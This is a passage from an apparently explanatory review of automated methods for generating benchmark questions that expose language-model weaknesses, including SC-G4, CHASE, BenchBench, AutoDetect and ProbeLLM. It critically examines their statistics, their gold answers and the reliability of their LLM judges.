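|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping skills | Calculation and conversion | 81.8% | 90% |
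| Overlapping skills | Coordinate geometry with graph interpretation | 81.6% | 95% |
| Extremely low granularity | Geometry combined with algebra | 83.4% | 70% |
| Extremely low granularity | Prealgebra and algebra | 83.0% | 90% |
| Low granularity | Modular arithmetic, divisibility and integer properties | 82.3% | 45% |
| Low granularity | Spatial reasoning and geometric theorems | 82.3% | 60% |
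| Mid granularity | Function evaluation and composition | 82.3% | 90% |
| Mid granularity | Linear equations and systems | 82.0% | 95% |
| High granularity | Function evaluation and basic transformations | 79.4% | 55% |
| High granularity | Integer arithmetic | 78.8% | 95% |

### How much the 45% result can support

Fu and colleagues emphasise the set on modular arithmetic, the arithmetic of remainders, where Llama solved nine of 20 problems (45%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 23% to 68%). The set was probably harder than MATH, but it is very uncertain how much harder. If Llama's true solve rate had been 77%, it would have solved nine or fewer about once in 500 tries, and the chance that at least one of ten sets would come out so low is still only about 2%.

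The other sets give little support to the method as a whole. The ten solve rates average 78.5%, slightly above the 77% for MATH, and six of the ten sets were easier than MATH. One reason is that a broad topic leaves room for easy problems, even when the prompt asks for challenging ones with several steps. Under the hypothesis about calculation and conversion, for example, Llama wrote a question about dividing 48 pieces of candy among eight friends.

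MATH is also an imperfect baseline, because people wrote its problems and Llama wrote the new ones. A better control would be problems Llama wrote from the same prompt with no hypothesis, or with one chosen at random. Without that control, it is unclear how much of the modular arithmetic set's difficulty came from the hypothesis and how much from the topic, since Llama may do worse on number theory than on the rest of MATH.

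Fu and colleagues conclude that more accurate hypotheses lead to harder problems, because in each of the five pairs Llama did worse on the set from the more accurate hypothesis. If accuracy made no difference, there would be a 1 in 32 chance of all five pairs coming out this way. But the two hypotheses in each pair differ in accuracy by less than one percentage point, and in the low-granularity pair they differ by about a hundredth of a point.

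The scores are far too noisy for such gaps to mean much. Fu and colleagues list two hypotheses that differ only in an article, yet the one about "a combination of Prealgebra and Algebra" has an accuracy of 63.6% and the one about "the combination of Prealgebra and Algebra" has 80.7%. They also didn't choose hypotheses quite as described, since the most accurate one at low granularity, with 82.6%, was not one of the two they used. Across all ten sets, the correlation between accuracy and solve rate is about −0.05, so accuracy is almost useless for predicting how hard the problems will be.

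The evidence on granularity is similarly thin. Low granularity produced the hardest problems, with an average solve rate of 52.5%, but each average comes from only two sets of 20. There is also no steady trend, since the average rises to 92.5% at mid granularity and then drops to 75% at high granularity. Fu and colleagues are right that overlapping topics are a poor basis for choosing what to test, but their results do not establish the best level of detail.

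The sample problems for function evaluation and composition also don't match their hypothesis. Most are linear equations and word problems about bakeries, car rentals and wages. Either Llama generated problems on the wrong topic, or the sample belongs to the other mid-granularity hypothesis, which is about linear equations. If Llama generated the wrong problems, the 90% solve rate doesn't test the hypothesis.

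Fu and colleagues acknowledge that 20 problems per hypothesis is a small sample. They also report that Llama wrote more flawed problems when they gave it more accurate hypotheses. They tried to filter out the flawed problems, but any that remained would have lowered the solve rate in the sets they expected to be hardest.

### Predicting a failure and explaining it

Even if a larger experiment showed that a hypothesis reliably predicts failure, the hypothesis could still be wrong about the cause. Fu and colleagues give three ways this might happen with a problem about modular arithmetic. Llama might fail because of the wording and succeed if someone rephrased the problem. It might fail because the solution is long, whatever the topic. Or it might make its mistake in a supporting skill, as can happen when a geometry problem requires solving a system of equations. Their prompt also forbade hypotheses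 that gave a reason for the failures, so the method could only produce associations between topics and errors.

Some of the new problems, which Llama wrote, are ambiguous. One asks for x(6) when x(g) = g/g-9+11/g. Under the standard order of operations, x(6) is 1 − 9 + 11/6, or about −6.17. But the intended formula may well have been g/(g − 9) + 11/g, which gives about −0.17. The problem comes from the set on function evaluation, where Llama solved 55%. A wrong answer to it could result from the missing brackets rather than from a weakness in evaluating functions.

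A problem from the modular arithmetic set asks for an x such that 9x and 30 leave the same remainder when divided by 99. That would make 9x − 30 a multiple of 99, and so of 9. But 30 is not a multiple of 9, so no such x exists. If Llama gives a number anyway, the cause may be an assumption that the problem has a solution, which is closer to the pattern Assumption of Existence in Self-Challenge than to a weakness in modular arithmetic.

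Research on artificial data, where the true rule is known, confirms that a hypothesis can predict well without explaining the data well. In *HypoBench*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) built datasets from rules they chose and tested whether models could recover them. They measured separately how well a hypothesis predicts new cases and how much of the true rule it captures. On the simplest datasets, the best model found 93.8% of the true rules. On harder datasets, for instance those with irrelevant details or rules that combined several features, the best result fell to 38.8%.

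In one example, a made-up social media post is labeled as coming from a Democratic voter. The rule behind the label used four features of the post, including opposition to corporate tax cuts and support for social justice. A model proposed instead that voters who support universal healthcare and climate action tend to be Democrats. This is sensible and predicts the right party, but neither healthcare nor climate was among the four features.

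Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026), in *The Architecture of Errors*, offer a useful way to keep these claims apart. They distinguish four levels at which people talk about errors:

- Failure events are single wrong answers, such as the 189 seed failures in Self-Challenge.
- Categories are the labels that researchers or models give to groups of events. The eight patterns in SC-G4, the hypotheses about Llama and the 17 main categories of ErrorAtlas all belong here.
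- Latent failure modes are the underlying groups of errors that the categories try to capture. Nobody can observe them directly, so a category is only a rough stand-in for them.
- Interventions are changes that remove errors, such as giving a model a Python interpreter so that it can run code.

Both Self-Challenge and the method for mathematics work with events and categories. GPT-4's failures on new questions from a pattern do not show that those questions share one underlying failure mode. The category also depends on how finely someone chose to divide the errors, as the five lists of mathematical topics show.

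Interventions provide better evidence about causes because they change one thing and keep the questions the same. Arbuzov and colleagues describe an intervention's effect on a category as the share of that category's errors it removes. One of their examples is PAL, a method in which a model writes a program to do its calculations. On GSM-Hard, a set of arithmetic word problems, PAL raised accuracy from 20.1% to 61.5%, removing about 52% of the errors. The remaining errors came from misunderstanding the problem. Before the intervention, these and the calculation errors would have counted as failures on the same type of question.

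Failed interventions are informative too. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a study in which feedback from running a program helped models correct syntax errors and undefined names, but not logic errors. They also point out that one intervention often reduces errors in several categories. A Python interpreter helps with arithmetic, counting, unit conversion and list handling. It would probably also fix most of GPT-4's errors on two SC-G4 patterns, counting and text manipulation, which is a further sign that the patterns overlap.

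An intervention can succeed without showing what caused the error. A Python interpreter has access to every letter of a word and carries out long series of steps without slips. If it solves the item about the auction house, GPT-4's trouble could have been with the letters or with the steps. Putting a space between the letters of each word would help separate these explanations, because most letters would then have their own token while the steps stayed the same. If GPT-4 still replaced letters wrongly or sorted the words in the wrong order, tokens would be an unlikely explanation.

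## Writing the new items, fixing the answers and grading

### How a model can write a question it cannot answer

GPT-4 wrote all 271 text manipulation items in SC-G4 but answered only 25 of them correctly. A model can write a question about swapping letters by a rule without doing the swap, just as a person can ask for the product of two ten-digit numbers without being able to work it out in their head. Chen and colleagues also told GPT-4 not to include possible answers with its questions, so writing the questions did not depend on being able to solve them.

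Writing a question can be much harder when it must have a particular answer. *Reverse Question Answering* (Balepur, Gu and colleagues, 2024) tested 16 models on answering questions and on writing questions to fit given answers, using 3,443 question-answer pairs. When the answers were numbers, the models were much better at answering questions than at writing them, and the gap exceeded 80 percentage points for some models. When the answers were names or other text, the models were slightly better at writing questions in 31 of 32 comparisons.

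In one case GPT-4 had to write a question whose only answer was 488. It asked for the sum of the first eight prime numbers, then correctly answered its own question with 77. Anthropic's Claude Opus correctly answered 33% of its own invalid questions, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain all of these errors. Balepur and colleagues read a sample of the invalid questions and found that the models had often tried to combine several steps, which is the kind of question benchmark builders want. A model that has to write both a hard question and its gold answer is therefore likely to produce some mismatched pairs, particularly when the answers are numbers.

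Tan, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Can I understand what I create?*, asked seven models to write paragraphs with an exact number of words, between 50 and 149, and then to count the words in a separate conversation. GPT-4's count matched the requested number in three cases out of 100, and no other model managed more than one. A mismatch could mean that the model wrote a paragraph of the wrong length or that it miscounted. Agreement can also be misleading. In the mathematics task, a model had to say whether a preset answer fitted the question it had written, so a model that always said yes would get full marks. Meta's small Llama 2 model scored 88% on this task and GPT-4 scored 24%, which probably doesn't reflect their relative mathematical ability.

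Writing a question of a chosen difficulty is even harder. *Ask-E* (2026) tests whether a model can write questions that fall within a specific gap in ability, and scores the questions by how other models perform on them. It treats this as a harder task than answering questions. In Self-Challenge, GPT-4 had the simpler task of writing questions it would get wrong, and it still failed 45% of the time.

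*Ask-E* also warns that automated benchmarks can only evaluate models weaker than the one that generated them. This is a serious limit if the generator supplies the gold answers, but SC-G4 largely avoids it because people determined its gold answers. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai et al., 2025) describes a training method that uses a majority vote instead. One model proposes a problem, a solver answers it several times, and the most common answer stands in for the correct one. This would be a poor way to produce gold answers for SC-G4, because if a model makes the same mistake most of the time, the vote will record that mistake as correct.

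### From eight patterns to 1,835 items

To build SC-G4, Chen and colleagues paired each of the eight patterns with each of 30 Wikipedia titles and had GPT-4 write ten questions at once for every pair. They removed 565 of the resulting 2,400 questions, including open-ended ones. One of these called for a combination of any two names of research centres at Stanford University in alphabetical order, which has many correct answers.

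The losses were uneven. Of the 300 questions for each pattern, 271 survived for text manipulation but only 179 for non-existent things. Of the 80 for each title, 77 survived for the ice hockey player Henrik Lundqvist and 39 for Murgon State School in Australia. Chen and colleagues do not break down the reasons for the losses. The pattern on which GPT-4 scores lowest ended up with the most items, but this lowers its overall score only slightly, to 44.96% from the 46.3% it would score if all eight patterns counted equally.

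Chen and colleagues measured the variety of the questions with the Distinct score, the number of different word sequences of a given length divided by the total number of sequences of that length. SC-G4 scored 70% for three-word sequences and 82% for four-word sequences. The three-word score was 88% for the pattern on popular information but 46% for text manipulation, where many questions have to spell out similar rules. For comparison, the word-sorting task in BIG-bench scored 42% without its repeated opening and 9% with it.

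Chen and colleagues conclude from these scores that the questions are diverse. But the scores measure only variety of wording, and two questions can share no phrases yet require the same steps. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that questions with the same pattern and title may be similar. If many are, the 1,835 items provide less information about a model than 1,835 dissimilar questions would.

### How people determined the gold answers

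Four annotators, all undergraduates in English programs, wrote the gold answers by checking and correcting GPT-4's. They received each question with its pattern and GPT-4's response, and could use search engines and software for analysing grammar. They could use a correct response as the gold answer, with or without changes, and they edited a wrong one until it was right.

This saves work, but an annotator who reads a fluent answer before working out their own may overlook a mistake in it. The mistake then becomes part of the gold answer, which favours GPT-4 over models that answer correctly. Seeing the pattern could have the opposite effect, because annotators learn from it that GPT-4 tends to fail questions of this kind.

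Annotators also had to check GPT-4's reasoning. One question asks how many words end in "s" in a sentence praising Henrik Lundqvist. The answer is three: "is", "as" and "goaltenders". GPT-4 also answered three but listed "Lundqvist" instead of "is", so its response is incorrect under the annotation rules. This is reasonable for finding weaknesses, but it makes GPT-4's score of 44.96% lower than it would be if only final answers counted.

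A published example suggests that annotators were not equally strict throughout. The question is about the energy efficiency of a solar-powered train that the Edinburgh and Northern Railway supposedly tested in 1858. According to the gold answer, no such train existed, and Charles Fritts invented the first solar cell in 1883. GPT-4 also rejected the premise but credited Bell Labs with the first solar cell, in 1954. Chen and colleagues list its response as correct, although it contradicts the gold answer about the solar cell. Accepting the response is sensible because the solar cell is a side issue, but it is not obvious which contradictions an annotator should accept.

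To control quality, Chen and colleagues had each annotator practise on 20 examples and then take a test. Passing required judging at least 90% of GPT-4's responses correctly and writing acceptable gold answers at least 90% of the time. After the main work, Chen and colleagues reviewed a random 10% of the annotations. If more than 5% of an annotator's work was unsatisfactory, the annotator had to redo all of it.

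The review would catch careless work but could easily miss a moderate error rate. If the four annotators shared the items equally, the review covered about 46 items from each, and an annotator would pass with up to two bad ones. An annotator with a true error rate of 8% would then pass about 28% of the time. Annotating the final benchmark cost roughly $2,600, at about $1.40 per item, so many research groups could have afforded to have a second person answer every question independently.

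### What the human accuracy figures measure

Chen and colleagues report three estimates of human performance on SC-G4:

| Stage | What people did | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Five people judged GPT-4's responses to 20 items | 81% |
| Test after training | The same task on 100 items | 90.2%, or 92.5% without the person who failed |
| Main annotation | First-round labels compared with the final labels | 96.73% |

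None of these is a human score on the benchmark, because people judged whether GPT-4's responses were right instead of answering the questions themselves. Comparing the 92.5% with GPT-4's 44.96% therefore doesn't show that people are twice as good at the questions. On the full benchmark, someone who marked every GPT-4 response as wrong would be right 55% of the time.

Two of the individual figures also have problems. Chen and colleagues describe the 81% as the accuracy of a majority vote, but a vote on 20 items can only give a multiple of 5%, so the figure is more likely the average of the five people's scores. The 96.73% probably overestimates accuracy. It corresponds to changes in 60 of the 1,835 labels, but the planned review covered only a tenth of the annotations, plus any that an annotator had to redo. A wrong label that nobody reviewed would count as correct.

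A proper human baseline would have people answer a sample of the questions without seeing GPT-4's response. Their accuracy would probably vary a lot between patterns, since almost anyone can count letters but few people know which band Ray Cooper toured with in the fall of 1989.

### A sound item and an impossible one

The item about "auction house executive director" is a sound question. The four words of its answer, "vxecutivv wirectoi zuctiom sousv", all differ in length, so only one order is correct. A few lines of code could produce the gold answer and check a model's response against it, without an annotator or a judge.

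The item about the king's taxes differs in that it has no answer of the kind it seems to call for. The king taxes only in years with a prime number of battles, but that number starts at 5 and keeps doubling, so it is never prime again.

One could defend the item as a test of reasoning, since its pattern calls for paradoxes and contradictions, and a careful solver can prove in two lines that the king never taxes a fourth time. A model that names a year is wrong. But the item is usable only if the gold answer is that he never does, and Chen and colleagues' paper does not print the gold answer for this item. If the annotator accepted a year from GPT-4, every model that reasons correctly loses the point.

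Even with the right gold answer, the item is a flawed test of the skill it appears to measure, following several logical steps. A model can handle primes and doubling and still get the item wrong because it assumes that the question has an answer. Having the number of battles rise by six every year instead of doubling would separate these abilities. The sequence would then be 5, 11, 17, 23, all of them prime, and the king would tax for the fourth time in the fourth year. A model that solves this version but names a year in the original has trouble with false premises rather than with logic.

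Other items are less clearly faulty but still leave the annotator a choice. One describes the elaborate iron gates of a London cemetery, designed by William Hosking, and asks which words have a "dependency relationship", meaning a grammatical link, with "iron gates". The word "gates" is linked to the verb "features", as its object, and to "elaborate", "designed" and "exhibit", which describe it. An annotator could reasonably list all four words or leave out the verb. If the gold answer used one list and the model's response used the other, they would differ even though neither is clearly wrong.

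### Grading with GPT-4

People graded only GPT-4's responses. For the other models, Chen and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge. It received the question, the gold answer and a model's response, and had to reply with one word, "correct" or "incorrect". Asking it to explain its decision first did not significantly improve the grading.

They tested the judge by having it grade GPT-4's own responses and comparing its verdicts with the human ones. It passed 95.89% of the responses that people considered correct (its recall), so it rarely rejected a correct answer. But it also passed a fair number of wrong ones, and people agreed with only 85.35% of its passing verdicts (its precision).

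These figures do not fit the rest of the paper. The share of all responses that a judge passes follows from the true accuracy, the recall and the precision:

share passed = accuracy × recall ÷ precision = 0.4496 × 0.9589 ÷ 0.8535 ≈ 0.505

GPT-4 should therefore score about 50.5% with itself as the judge, but Chen and colleagues' results table gives 47.63%, a difference of about 53 items. Other results in the paper allow two more estimates of how often the judge passes a wrong answer. One comes from its verdicts on the 1,010 items that people judged GPT-4 to have failed, and the other from a separate set of 115 items with gold answers that people wrote without GPT-4's help. On that separate set, precision was 87.14% and recall was 96.83%, which is consistent with the judge passing 70 answers, 61 of them right.

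| Basis for the estimate | Wrong answers that the judge passed |
|---|---|
| Precision and recall on all 1,835 items | About 13% |
| Verdicts on the 1,010 items that GPT-4 failed | 7.5% |
| Separate set of 115 items | About 17% |

The verdicts on the 1,010 failures fit the 47.63% in the results table and imply a precision of about 91%. Chen and colleagues don't explain why this differs from their 85.35%, but they may have calculated that figure from a different run of the judge or an earlier version of the labels. The third estimate is based on only 52 wrong answers, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

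None of this changes the finding that GPT-4 fails about half of the questions, because that figure comes from human grading. It matters more for results on individual patterns. On questions about events in particular periods, the judge scored GPT-4 at 43%, five points higher than people did. On questions about non-existent things, it was slightly stricter.

The judge's errors also depend on whose answers it grades. On the 1,010 items that GPT-4 failed, the judge passed only 1.81% of the responses from Llama 2-Chat, a much smaller model. Even if all of those passes were mistakes, the judge passed GPT-4's wrong answers about four times as often. The judge may have the same gaps in knowledge as the model it grades, or GPT-4's mistakes may be harder to spot. The gold answers for these items are also edited versions of GPT-4's responses, so the two may look alike. Whatever the reason, the error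 rate measured on GPT-4's responses cannot be used to correct the scores of other models.

Many of these errors are avoidable. Code can exactly grade most items on counting and text manipulation, as well as other tasks with a single short answer. ProbeLLM, a later automated system, uses tools to check answers. Questions about history or non-existent things still need a person or a judge to grade them.

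### Building the problem around a known answer

Another way to secure gold answers is to build a larger problem from small ones whose answers are known. *How to Get Your LLM to Generate Challenging Problems for Evaluation* (Patel, Reddy and Bahdanau, 2025) does this with a method called CHASE, and the resulting problem is hard even for the model that generated it. The paper points out that if a model instead writes a complex problem and then solves it to obtain the gold answer, the problem is one that the model can solve.

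For arithmetic, the generator, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, receives a word problem and its answer, such as 4 for the number of pens Jack has. It writes a continuation that uses the answer without stating it, such as "Jill has three times as many pens as Jack has now", which makes the new answer 12. Two other models then solve the continuation alone, given that Jack has 4 pens. If either gets a different answer, CHASE discards the continuation and tries again. Otherwise it joins the original problem to the continuation, leaves out the 4, and asks only about Jill's pens. The result can start another round, up to a depth of eight steps. The finished problems have an average depth of 3.5.

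CHASE uses the same idea for two other tasks. To test how well models read long documents, the generator first writes a question and its answer, then spreads the parts of the answer over several documents and adds other documents on similar but irrelevant points. To test programming, it writes a function that uses several existing functions, and Patel and colleagues run the code to check that it works. A model taking the test has to write that function from a description, after finding the existing functions it needs among about 100 irrelevant ones.

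The method depends on checking being easier than solving, at least for small steps. *UQ* (2025) provides some support for this. On 500 difficult questions from Humanity's Last Exam, more capable models were better at both answering and judging another model's answers, but judging improved faster.

Patel and colleagues reviewed 100 items from each of the three benchmarks and found six errors in the reading set, three in the programming set and seven in the arithmetic set. When they asked a model directly for more complex arithmetic problems, 34 out of 100 had errors, so the checks on small steps help. The arithmetic benchmark of 500 problems cost only about $40 in model fees, not counting the development of the method.

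The problems were hard for the models of the time. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored highest on all three benchmarks, with 63.2% on reading, 38.2% on programming and 65.4% on arithmetic. GPT-4o-mini solved 48.4% of the arithmetic problems it had helped to write, compared with 94.2% on GSM8K, a standard set of school-level problems. GSM8K was one of the two sources of the starting problems.

Some of this difficulty comes from adversarial filtering. Patel and colleagues discarded about 75% of the arithmetic problems that GPT-4o-mini could solve. Judging from its final score, GPT-4o-mini had probably solved close to 80% of the problems before this step. But filtering alone doesn't explain the difficulty, because they filtered the directly requested problems in the same proportion, and three leading models still solved 83% to 89% of those.

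Gemini 1.5 Pro failed about 35 of every 100 arithmetic problems, so if it failed all seven of the faulty ones, they would account for a fifth of its apparent mistakes. Patel and colleagues suggest giving the finished problems to several other models and discarding any problem on which most of them agree on an answer other than the gold one. This would remove many wrong gold answers, but it would also remove sound problems on which most models make the same mistake, and these are the most interesting ones in a search for common weaknesses.

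CHASE could strengthen parts of SC-G4. A generator could build text manipulation items one letter operation at a time, with code checking each result. The method is less suited to finding a model's weaknesses, because it makes problems hard by adding steps or irrelevant text. It also discards any step that the checking models get wrong, so a weakness within a single step, such as failure to recall an obscure fact, tends to be left out of the benchmark.

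### Many generators and many answerers

*BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared how well models write benchmarks. In most of the study, six models wrote items with gold answers and ten models answered them. The items covered computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about what other people think. The models that wrote the items worked from a summary of each subject's topics and terms, and had quotas for difficulty, question format and the share of "adversarial" items, which were meant to expose a model's weak points.

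Zheng and colleagues graded responses with exact rules wherever they could and used a judge model for the rest, about 22%. Another model, given the question, the gold answer and some of the models' responses, could flag an item as ambiguous, badly posed or having a wrong gold answer. After this check and simpler format checks, 14,893 of the 16,669 items remained.

The removal rates are directly relevant to Self-Challenge:

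| Type of item | Written | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12,620 | 8.1% |
| Adversarial | 4,038 | 18.5% |
| Lowest difficulty level | 2,272 | 4.3% |
| Highest difficulty level | 1,554 | 19.9% |

When Zheng and colleagues asked a model for questions that other models would get wrong, the share they had to discard more than doubled. Self-Challenge makes only such requests, and its removal rate of 23.5% is similar to the rate for those questions, although Chen and colleagues used different criteria.

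Zheng and colleagues also measured discrimination, which is how strongly success on an item correlates with success on the rest of the test. An item with a wrong gold answer usually has low or negative discrimination, because strong models are more likely than weak ones to be marked wrong on it. Generators that had more items discarded also had lower average discrimination on their remaining items (correlation −0.62). Zheng and colleagues conclude that many question sets look hard because they are faulty.

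The conclusion is plausible, but the correlation supports it only weakly because it compares just six generators. GPT-5 mini had both the fewest discarded items and the highest discrimination. Among the other five generators, the correlation is about −0.15.

It is also unclear how accurate the flags are. Two people reviewed 146 items, and at least one of them found a fatal flaw in five, but they agreed on only one of those five. That is too little evidence to show whether the automatic checks remove the right items. The method's main strength is the large number of answers to each item. If several strong models agree on an answer that differs from the gold one, a person should look at the item. SC-G4 has no such check because its annotators saw only GPT-4's response.

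### When an apparent failure is not one

Automatic checks can badly overstate a model's failures. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) started from requests that two commercial models should refuse and usually did. A program reworded the requests, and three classifiers decided by majority vote whether the models now complied. They flagged 312 cases in which a model had refused the original request but seemed to accept the new version. After three people checked every case, only 19 (6.1%) remained.

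Most of the false failures came from bad items. In 159 cases, the rewording had changed the meaning of the request so much that answering it was no longer a failure. In another 94, the meaning was the same or possibly the same, but people judged that the model had not complied. The remaining 40 were unclear, or the reviewers could not agree on them.

An ordinary quality check would not have revealed the problem. Moshood and colleagues also reviewed a broader sample of 150 reworded requests and found that 89.3% kept the original intent, compared with only 28.2% of the 312 flagged cases. Most of the program's output was sound, but the unsound items were far more likely to look like failures. These models and tasks are very different from those in SC-G4, so the 6.1% figure doesn't apply there, but the same mechanism operates in any benchmark built by looking for errors.

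Faulty items distort the results more when the model rarely fails. Suppose that 5% of a benchmark's items are faulty and that a model appears to fail all of them. If the model also fails half of the sound items, about 10% of its apparent failures are false. If it fails only 2% of the sound items, about 72% are false. GPT-4 failed so many SC-G4 items that a few faulty ones would hardly change the overall result. For a model that answers nearly everything correctly, the same faulty items could account for most of its apparent failures. Reviewing a random 10% of annotations, as Chen and colleagues did, would not be enough in that case, and someone would have to check each failed item.

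## Systems that automate the loop

In Self-Challenge, people found the seed failures, graded GPT-4's answers, commented on the patterns and corrected the gold answers. Five other systems use language models, code or a reference text for most of these jobs. This makes each question much cheaper to produce, but the system then has to confirm without human help that an apparent failure is real.

### AutoDetect

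*AutoDetect* (Cheng, Lu and colleagues, 2024) divides the work into three roles, each played by a language model. The examiner starts from a description of a task, such as writing Python code, and breaks it into specific points to test. The questioner writes five questions for each point. The target model answers them, and GPT-4 scores each answer out of ten against a reference answer that it also wrote. A score of three or less counts as a failure. The questioner then receives the earlier questions ranked by score and writes new ones that are likely to cause more failures. The assessor reads the low-scoring answers and proposes further points to test, which the examiner adds to its list.

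AutoDetect needs no seed failures or human comments. Across instruction-following, mathematics and coding, Llama-2-7B-Chat failed 69.0% of its questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo failed 36.1%, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the best of the ten models, failed 21.5%. Each model received questions adapted to it, so these are not scores on a common test.

Three people reviewed a sample of 150 questions. They judged 98.0% of the questions reasonable but only 87.3% of the reference answers correct, and they agreed with 88.7% of GPT-4's verdicts on whether the target model had failed. If GPT-4 misjudged Llama-3-70B-Instruct's answers at the implied rate of 11.3%, and mostly by marking acceptable answers as failures, these errors could account for half of that model's reported failures.

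### Stochastic error ascent

Song, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base*, took their gold answers from Wikipedia instead of from a model's knowledge. Their collection has 28.8 million paragraphs, far too many to ask about, so their method, stochastic error ascent, works within a fixed budget and looks for new failures near old ones. Each round has four steps:

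1. The method picks 40 paragraphs, at random in the first round.
2. GPT-4o writes 25 multiple-choice questions per paragraph. These include reworded versions, so that one awkward phrasing does not decide the result.
3. Any paragraph on which the target model gets more than half the questions wrong becomes a "source error".
4. The method looks for the paragraphs most similar to the source errors and draws the next 40 from them. It drops a source error if the paragraphs it led to have an average error rate below 50%.

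The method measures similarity using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from texts. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

Twenty rounds produce 20,000 questions, which cost about $30 to write. The eight target models failed 38% of the questions on average, compared with 30% of those from AutoBencher, an earlier system that also builds tests from Wikipedia. The gap was large for DeepSeek-V3 (42% versus 26%) and small for DeepSeek-R1 (30% versus 27%). Each error cost about 0.6 cents to find, compared with 5.4 cents using AutoBencher. Song and colleagues also report finding 40.7 times as many errors as another system, Automated Capability Discovery, but this figure is less meaningful because it compares a count of failed paragraphs with a count of failed tasks.

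The similarity search seems to help. When Song and colleagues replaced it with random selection for four of the models, the cumulative error rate barely rose over the 20 rounds.

Five students compared 1,000 of the answers with their source paragraphs and found every one correct. This is strong evidence that GPT-4o copied the facts accurately, with a true error rate probably below 0.3%. The check doesn't show whether the questions make sense without the paragraphs. For example, "In what year did the club move to its new stadium?" would pass if the paragraph gave the year, although nobody could answer it without knowing which club.

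The method is better at finding errors than at describing them. A model summarised the errors into patterns such as "Unfamiliar with Locational Details" and "Issues in Pattern Recognition", which are as vague as many of the patterns Llama-3-70B produced with the Self-Challenge procedure. The search can also miss weaknesses in subjects that the first 40 paragraphs did not cover, because every later round stays close to earlier failures.

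### How ProbeLLM chooses the next question

*PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that is also designed to move away from earlier failures. ProbeLLM starts with questions from an existing benchmark and keeps some that the target model fails. It then grows two trees of questions from these, in which each new question is the "child" of an earlier one.

In the broad search, which Huang and colleagues call Macro, ProbeLLM groups its earlier questions by topic and picks a typical one from each group. It then tells the generator, usually OpenAI's GPT-5.2, to write a question on a topic none of them covers. In the local search, called Micro, the generator keeps the topic of one question but changes details such as a name or a quantity.

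To decide which branch to extend, ProbeLLM gives each child v of a question u the score

p̂(v) + β √( log N(u) ÷ N(v) )

N(v) is the number of questions ProbeLLM has generated through v, and p̂(v) is the share of them that the target model failed. N(u) is the same count for v's parent, u. As in HypoGeniC's reward for hypotheses, the second term is a bonus for options with few trials, and β sets its size. ProbeLLM follows the child with the highest score and repeats the comparison among that child's children until it reaches a question that has room for another child. It uses the same rule to choose between the broad and local trees.

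Suppose that N(u) is 40 and that β is 0.5:

| | Child A | Child B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions generated | 30 | 5 |
| Failures | 18 | 2 |
| Failure rate | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Bonus | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Score | 0.78 | 0.83 |

ProbeLLM extends B even though A has the higher failure rate, because five questions are too few to rule B out. If the target model answers the next question correctly, B's score drops to 0.73 and the search returns to A, but a wrong answer raises B's score to 0.89 and keeps the search on B. A branch with no trials would score 0.96, so the search tends to try new branches early.

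The rule treats all failures alike. If the generator often gets the gold answer wrong on some kind of question, that branch will have a high failure rate and the search will focus more on it. Faulty items therefore do more damage here than in a system that picks questions at random. The rule also doesn't reward finding a new pattern over another example of a known one, although Huang and colleagues say they aim to find many different patterns.

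They support the local search with a short proof. If every variant of a failed question has at least a probability p of causing another failure, then n independent variants will reveal the pattern with probability of at least

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.3 and n = 5, this is 83%. But "revealing the pattern" means only that the model also fails at least one variant, and two failures on versions of the same question are weak evidence of a general weakness. The proof also assumes that failures cluster around similar questions, which is much of what the search is meant to establish.

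Unlike Song and colleagues, who tested their search against random selection, Huang and colleagues did not make that comparison for their rule. They found no clear relationship between the error rate and the balance of broad and local search. They take this as support for letting the rule set the balance, but the result would be the same if the balance made little difference.

### Checking answers and describing patterns

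The generator can run Python code and search the web while it writes a question and works out the gold answer. If its code fails, it receives the error message and can retry up to three times before ProbeLLM discards the question. GPT-5.2 then acts as the judge.

ProbeLLM next groups the failures. GPT-5.2 describes how each answer differs from the gold answer, and ProbeLLM embeds this description together with the question. Embedding the questions alone would group the failures by subject, with all the chemistry questions together whatever went wrong. The clustering algorithm HDBSCAN then finds dense groups and leaves out isolated failures.

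To describe a group, a language model receives a few typical failures from the group's centre. It also receives failures from the edge, each paired with the most similar question that the target answered correctly, to show where the weakness stops. Self-Challenge used GPT-4's correct answers for a similar purpose, but GPT-4 had to find the relevant contrast in a mixed list of 40 questions.

In one published pattern about database design, the target model created separate tables for books and authors but also kept an author column in the book table, so a change to an author's name would have to be made twice. This is a real mistake, and the description is much more specific than "Misunderstanding of Instructions". The pattern also attributes the mistake to copying common templates, but the failures alone are not enough to establish that cause.

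The example also shows a gap in the checks. Huang and colleagues restrict ProbeLLM to questions with a definite answer, but this question asks the model to design a library database and justify the design. Many designs would be acceptable, so a judge that compares the answer with a single reference design could reject a good answer.

A second pattern covers long calculations on 32-bit numbers, in which one early error makes the final result wrong. According to the pattern's description, the target model also invented definitions for functions, which suggests that some questions used functions without defining them.

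### ProbeLLM's error rates

Huang and colleagues tested 12 models with 100 generated questions for each of five starting benchmarks. MMLU covers academic subjects, SuperGLUE covers language understanding, MBPP consists of short programming tasks, and TruthfulQA asks questions that invite common misconceptions. The fifth is HellaSwag. These are the error rates for seven of the models:

| Target model | MMLU | SuperGLUE | MBPP | HellaSwag | TruthfulQA |
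|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86% | 71% | 90% | 75% | 78% |
| GPT-4o mini | 65% | 65% | 76% | 71% | 56% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68% | 50% | 62% | 59% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38% | 46% | 54% | 43% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 36% | 43% | 46% | 41% | 43% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47% | 39% | 39% | 35% | 39% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 36% | 31% | 32% | 46% | 40% |

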